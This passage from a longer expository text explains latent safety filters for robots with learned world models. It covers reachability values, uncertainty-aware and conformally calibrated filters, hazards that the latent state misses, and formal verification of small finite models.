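The concepts were also unusually easy to read in these games. Each cell is a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and the encoder processes one cell at a time, so there are no shadows, changing viewpoints or hidden objects to handle. The method also assumes that the rules are complete and that nothing happens by chance. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning missing rules from data, but warn that weaker knowledge may allow "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network satisfies the rules while attaching the wrong meanings to the names. For instance, if neither the rules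 nor the labels distinguished lava from a harmless red tile, the encoder could confuse the two, much as plate_is_dirty could have depended on a shadow.

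## Safety checks computed inside a learned model

A program can check a robot's latent states even if nobody can read them, and reject an action that the model predicts will end in a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a check, called a latent safety filter. A person or another program controls the robot, and the filter overrides an action when the world model predicts that failure would soon be unavoidable.

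### The point of no return

The filter uses reachability analysis, a method that engineers have mostly applied to hand-written equations and collisions. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin of a state s, which is negative if the robot has already failed. The safety value of s is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the robot can reach from it:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the predicted next state. The value is therefore the lowest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best from now on. If it is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

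Suppose a robot pushes a cup towards the edge of a polished table. The margin is the cup's distance from the edge in centimetres. The robot can pull the cup back only if it is sliding slowly. The calculation starts with the present margin of every state and applies the formula to all the states repeatedly until the values stop changing.

| State | Possible next states | Present margin | After one round | After two rounds |
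|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. at rest | 1 or 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2. sliding slowly | 1 or 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3. sliding fast | 4 | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| 4. sliding fast, near the edge | 5 | 2 | −5 | −5 |
| 5. over the edge | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In state 3 the cup is still 10 centimetres from the edge, but the state's value is already −5. The filter allows a push from state 1 to state 2, which has a value of 20. If the person pushes again, the model predicts state 3, so the filter pulls the cup back instead. A check of the current margin alone would raise no alarm until the cup fell.

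Nakamura and colleagues replaced f with a learned world model and ℓ with a classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed. The latent state for their real robot has 98,304 numbers, too many for a table of values, so they trained a neural network to approximate the values, using sequences predicted by the world model. Training this network requires no further spills, but the world model's training data must include some.

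### Toppling blocks and an open bag of sweets

In the first test, a simulated car had to steer around an obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. Using images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe in 240 of 250 starting states where safety was possible. A version that received the car's true position and equations did so in 246.

Next, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when that estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. The table gives results as percentages of 50 trials.

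| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fallen blocks until step 28.

A real Franka arm then had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills, and people labelled the failures by hand. To get a dangerous controller, the team trained one on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift bags by the wrong end. With an open bag, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts. The filter reduced this to 4 attempts, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not hinder a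 good controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts with or without it.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags but that the world model could not predict how the stiffer bags would move.

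### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

A learned model can predict a safe outcome when it encounters something absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car driving into an unfamiliar obstacle. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

The safety filter UNISafe trains several extra networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in unfamiliar ones. UNISafe measures how much the predictions differ, leaving out the randomness that each network predicts, and treats a state as a failure if the difference exceeds a threshold. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from known failures and from states where the predictions are unreliable.

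Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recordings held back from training. With 99 recordings, the program finds the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps in each recording stay below, then uses the 95th lowest level as the threshold. The level for a new recording from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar situation will set off the alarm.

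A simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also left 8% of attempts unfinished, up from 1%. On a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe reduced the number of collapses when the team replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch on which a simulated car went 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the model's actual errors, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the worst value within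 that distance of the next prediction ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

In the cup example, a prediction of state 2 normally has a value of 20. If recent errors are large enough to put state 3 within the radius, the value becomes −5 and the filter stops the first push.

The program adjusts the radius during the run, aiming for errors to exceed it on 20% of steps. It does this through a working rate that starts at 0.20. Each miss, a step where the error exceeds the radius, lowers the rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius. Every other step raises the rate by 0.01, so the changes cancel when one step in five is a miss. A cap calibrated on earlier recordings limits the radius.

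Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often errors exceed the radius. With the settings of their simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the share of such steps over a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T.

For 100 steps, the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius up to 47% of the time. It also does not cover how often the robot fails, which can only be measured in experiments.

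Their main experiment used a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws under four filters, 480 runs in all. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while the other two mostly didn't. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. But the new filter becomes more cautious only after the model has made an error, which is too late if the first error causes the accident.

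### Hazards missing from the latent state

A proof that a latent filter prevents failure would require at least that the latent state represents the hazard, the prediction error is bounded, people labelled failures correctly, and the learned values and overriding actions are right. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee, because errors in its learned parts can combine.

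Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the first premise with a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not supposed to exceed 72°C, but its temperature is hard to judge from an ordinary camera. With only that camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

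Before the robot acts, researchers can measure how much information an encoded image contains about the safety label. Kim and colleagues use mutual information, scaled so that 0 means none and 1 means the image fully determines the label. Images from the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and those from the infrared camera 0.80. Plain accuracy hid the ordinary camera's weakness, because a classifier using it was right 87% of the time, even though the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images was only 63%.

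They also trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With its filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using the infrared camera. But the ordinary images revealed little about the temperature, so the robot lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting helps, even though it couldn't detect when lifting was needed.

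Calibration can compensate for missing information, but the filter then blocks safe actions. In a second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues calibrated two filters to allow about 12% of spills, one with a camera and one with both a camera and a touch sensor. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both allowed 14% of spills. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pouring motions, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

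The latent state can lack the information a safety check needs even when the model's predictions are perfect. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change, a controller can still balance the pole, and the model can predict both values exactly while the cart rolls off the track. In two simulated runs, the latent states were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions could tell the runs apart.

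Their theorem gives a lower limit on true safety when the hidden differences are bounded:

true safety ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The first term accounts for the model's prediction error γ, with constants L and α that depend on the filter's safety function. D is the largest drop in safety between reachable states that share a latent state. Suppose safety falls linearly from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge, and the encoder can't distinguish a cart at the centre from one three quarters of the way to the edge. Then D is at least 0.75 for a reference state at the centre.

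In experiments with 60 small encoders, those trained without a safety term had a typical estimated D of 0.80. Training the others to preserve the cart's position cut this to 0.03, although their prediction error was slightly larger on average. Low prediction error is therefore as unreliable a guide to safety as it is to planning. Estimating D required the true states, which a robot working from images doesn't have.

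In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or dangerous. They sort similar latent states and actions into groups and calculate the share of safe actions that fall into a group with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all of these safe actions to avoid every recorded dangerous one.

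In one test, a ball in a simulated maze had to avoid a block visible only in the camera images. In the planner's latent state, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a group with a dangerous one. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, the share was 44% to 46%. Researchers then trained ordinary classifiers as filters and calibrated each to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

| | Planner's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
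|---|---|---|
| dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| dangerous actions accepted when the block was the hazard | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

Both filters met the target on average, but the first missed far more of the collisions with the block. The guarantee averages over all hazards, so a filter can satisfy it while missing almost every instance of one hazard.

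### Prediction errors and failure labels

Engineers can measure prediction error wherever the robot has been by comparing the model's predictions with the images that follow. To bound the error in every state the robot might reach, they need an assumption. Conformal methods assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but a filter changes the runs whenever it intervenes. Cao and Bansal point out that their assumption can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. The maze filters were calibrated on random actions, which also may not resemble the unusual actions chosen by a planner that exploits model errors.

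Other methods account for the model's error during planning. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) surrounds a planned path with a tube of latent states that is calibrated to contain the real path with a stated probability, and applies the method to a real rope. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a filter against deliberate disturbances to the model's predictions. These methods protect against errors up to the size they allow for.

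The labels are easier to check, since people can look at a sample of recordings again. But calibrating on wrong labels doesn't expose the errors. In the rice task, for example, a spill counted only if more than five grains were visible, so the guarantee doesn't cover a spill of three. In the maze study, the training labels missed collisions during a push, and the researchers corrected the labels only for calibration and testing. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a failure with an image while the robot is in use. This makes the definition of failure easier to change, but the filter still has to determine which other scenes are similar enough to the image to count as failures.

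### Verifying a small copy of a large model

Model checkers like those NASA used on Remote Agent can't search a continuous latent space exhaustively, because it contains infinitely many states. One can instead learn a small model with finitely many states, measure how far it differs from the original system, and verify the small model.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, do this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their method learns the finite model together with a simplified copy of the controller. Let L be the average gap between the small model's predictions and what really happens, and let γ, slightly below 1, be a factor that gives later events less weight. Ignoring rewards, the two systems' discounted probabilities of an event such as reaching a goal safely differ on average by at most

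γL / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is about 0.1, so if the probability computed in the small model is 95%, the real one should typically be at least 85%. With L = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which is useless. The programmers can estimate L from samples, but the average can hide large errors in rare situations. A second bound, for individual states that share a cell of the small model, grows as the robot visits them less often.

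The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps returning to the same range of situations, as it does when each attempt starts over, and that no cell mixes states with different labels. The second assumption failed for the wax and the maze. In experiments, the method produced its simplified controllers up to ten times faster than an earlier version of the method, and the researchers verified properties about the time until failure.

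In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) seek a guarantee that doesn't rely on an average. They divide a latent space into cells and connect each cell to every cell the system might enter next, given a bound on the prediction error. If every path along these connections reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, the real system will too. Some connections may represent moves the real system never makes, so a safe system can fail the check. The method handled a 26-dimensional system controlled by a neural network. It assumes that sensors report the full state and that the unknown dynamics are smooth to a known degree. No finite set of samples can prove this smoothness, because the dynamics could change sharply between samples.

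*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes doing this kind of verification continuously while a robot learns. It builds on results such as the measurable error of finite models and a theorem on when a new controller is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one. The rest is a research programme without experiments, in four parts: rewards derived from logical specifications, verification during learning, error estimates updated as the robot explores, and language models that write new world models as programs for a model checker.

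In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the robot has hardly any data on the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has learned more. This would address the weakness of average errors. However, Delgrange notes that verification could become a bottleneck and that errors in the generated models or specifications could grow with each revision.

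### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Delgrange's programme is close to a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which combines a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The obvious objection, which the wet cup illustrated, is that no proof covers the match between the model and the world.

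The proponents answer that the model doesn't have to be exact if it represents its own uncertainty. It can allow a range of outcomes wide enough to include the real one, and people can examine and test it separately from the AI system. Reed and colleagues' extra connections show how this can work, but the objection still partly applies because their proof depends on a smoothness bound that somebody has to supply. The answer is convincing for systems whose physics is understood well enough for engineers to justify such a bound, but nobody has yet justified one for a camera-equipped robot in a kitchen.

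Researchers have since built several of the necessary parts, though not always with this proposal in mind. They can calibrate filters, estimate whether a latent state omits a hazard, and verify finite models under stated assumptions. A robot can also check its model while it acts, as Cao and Bansal's does, and switch to a cautious action when the predictions go wrong. This helps only if a safe action is still available when the robot detects the error, and it may detect the error too late.
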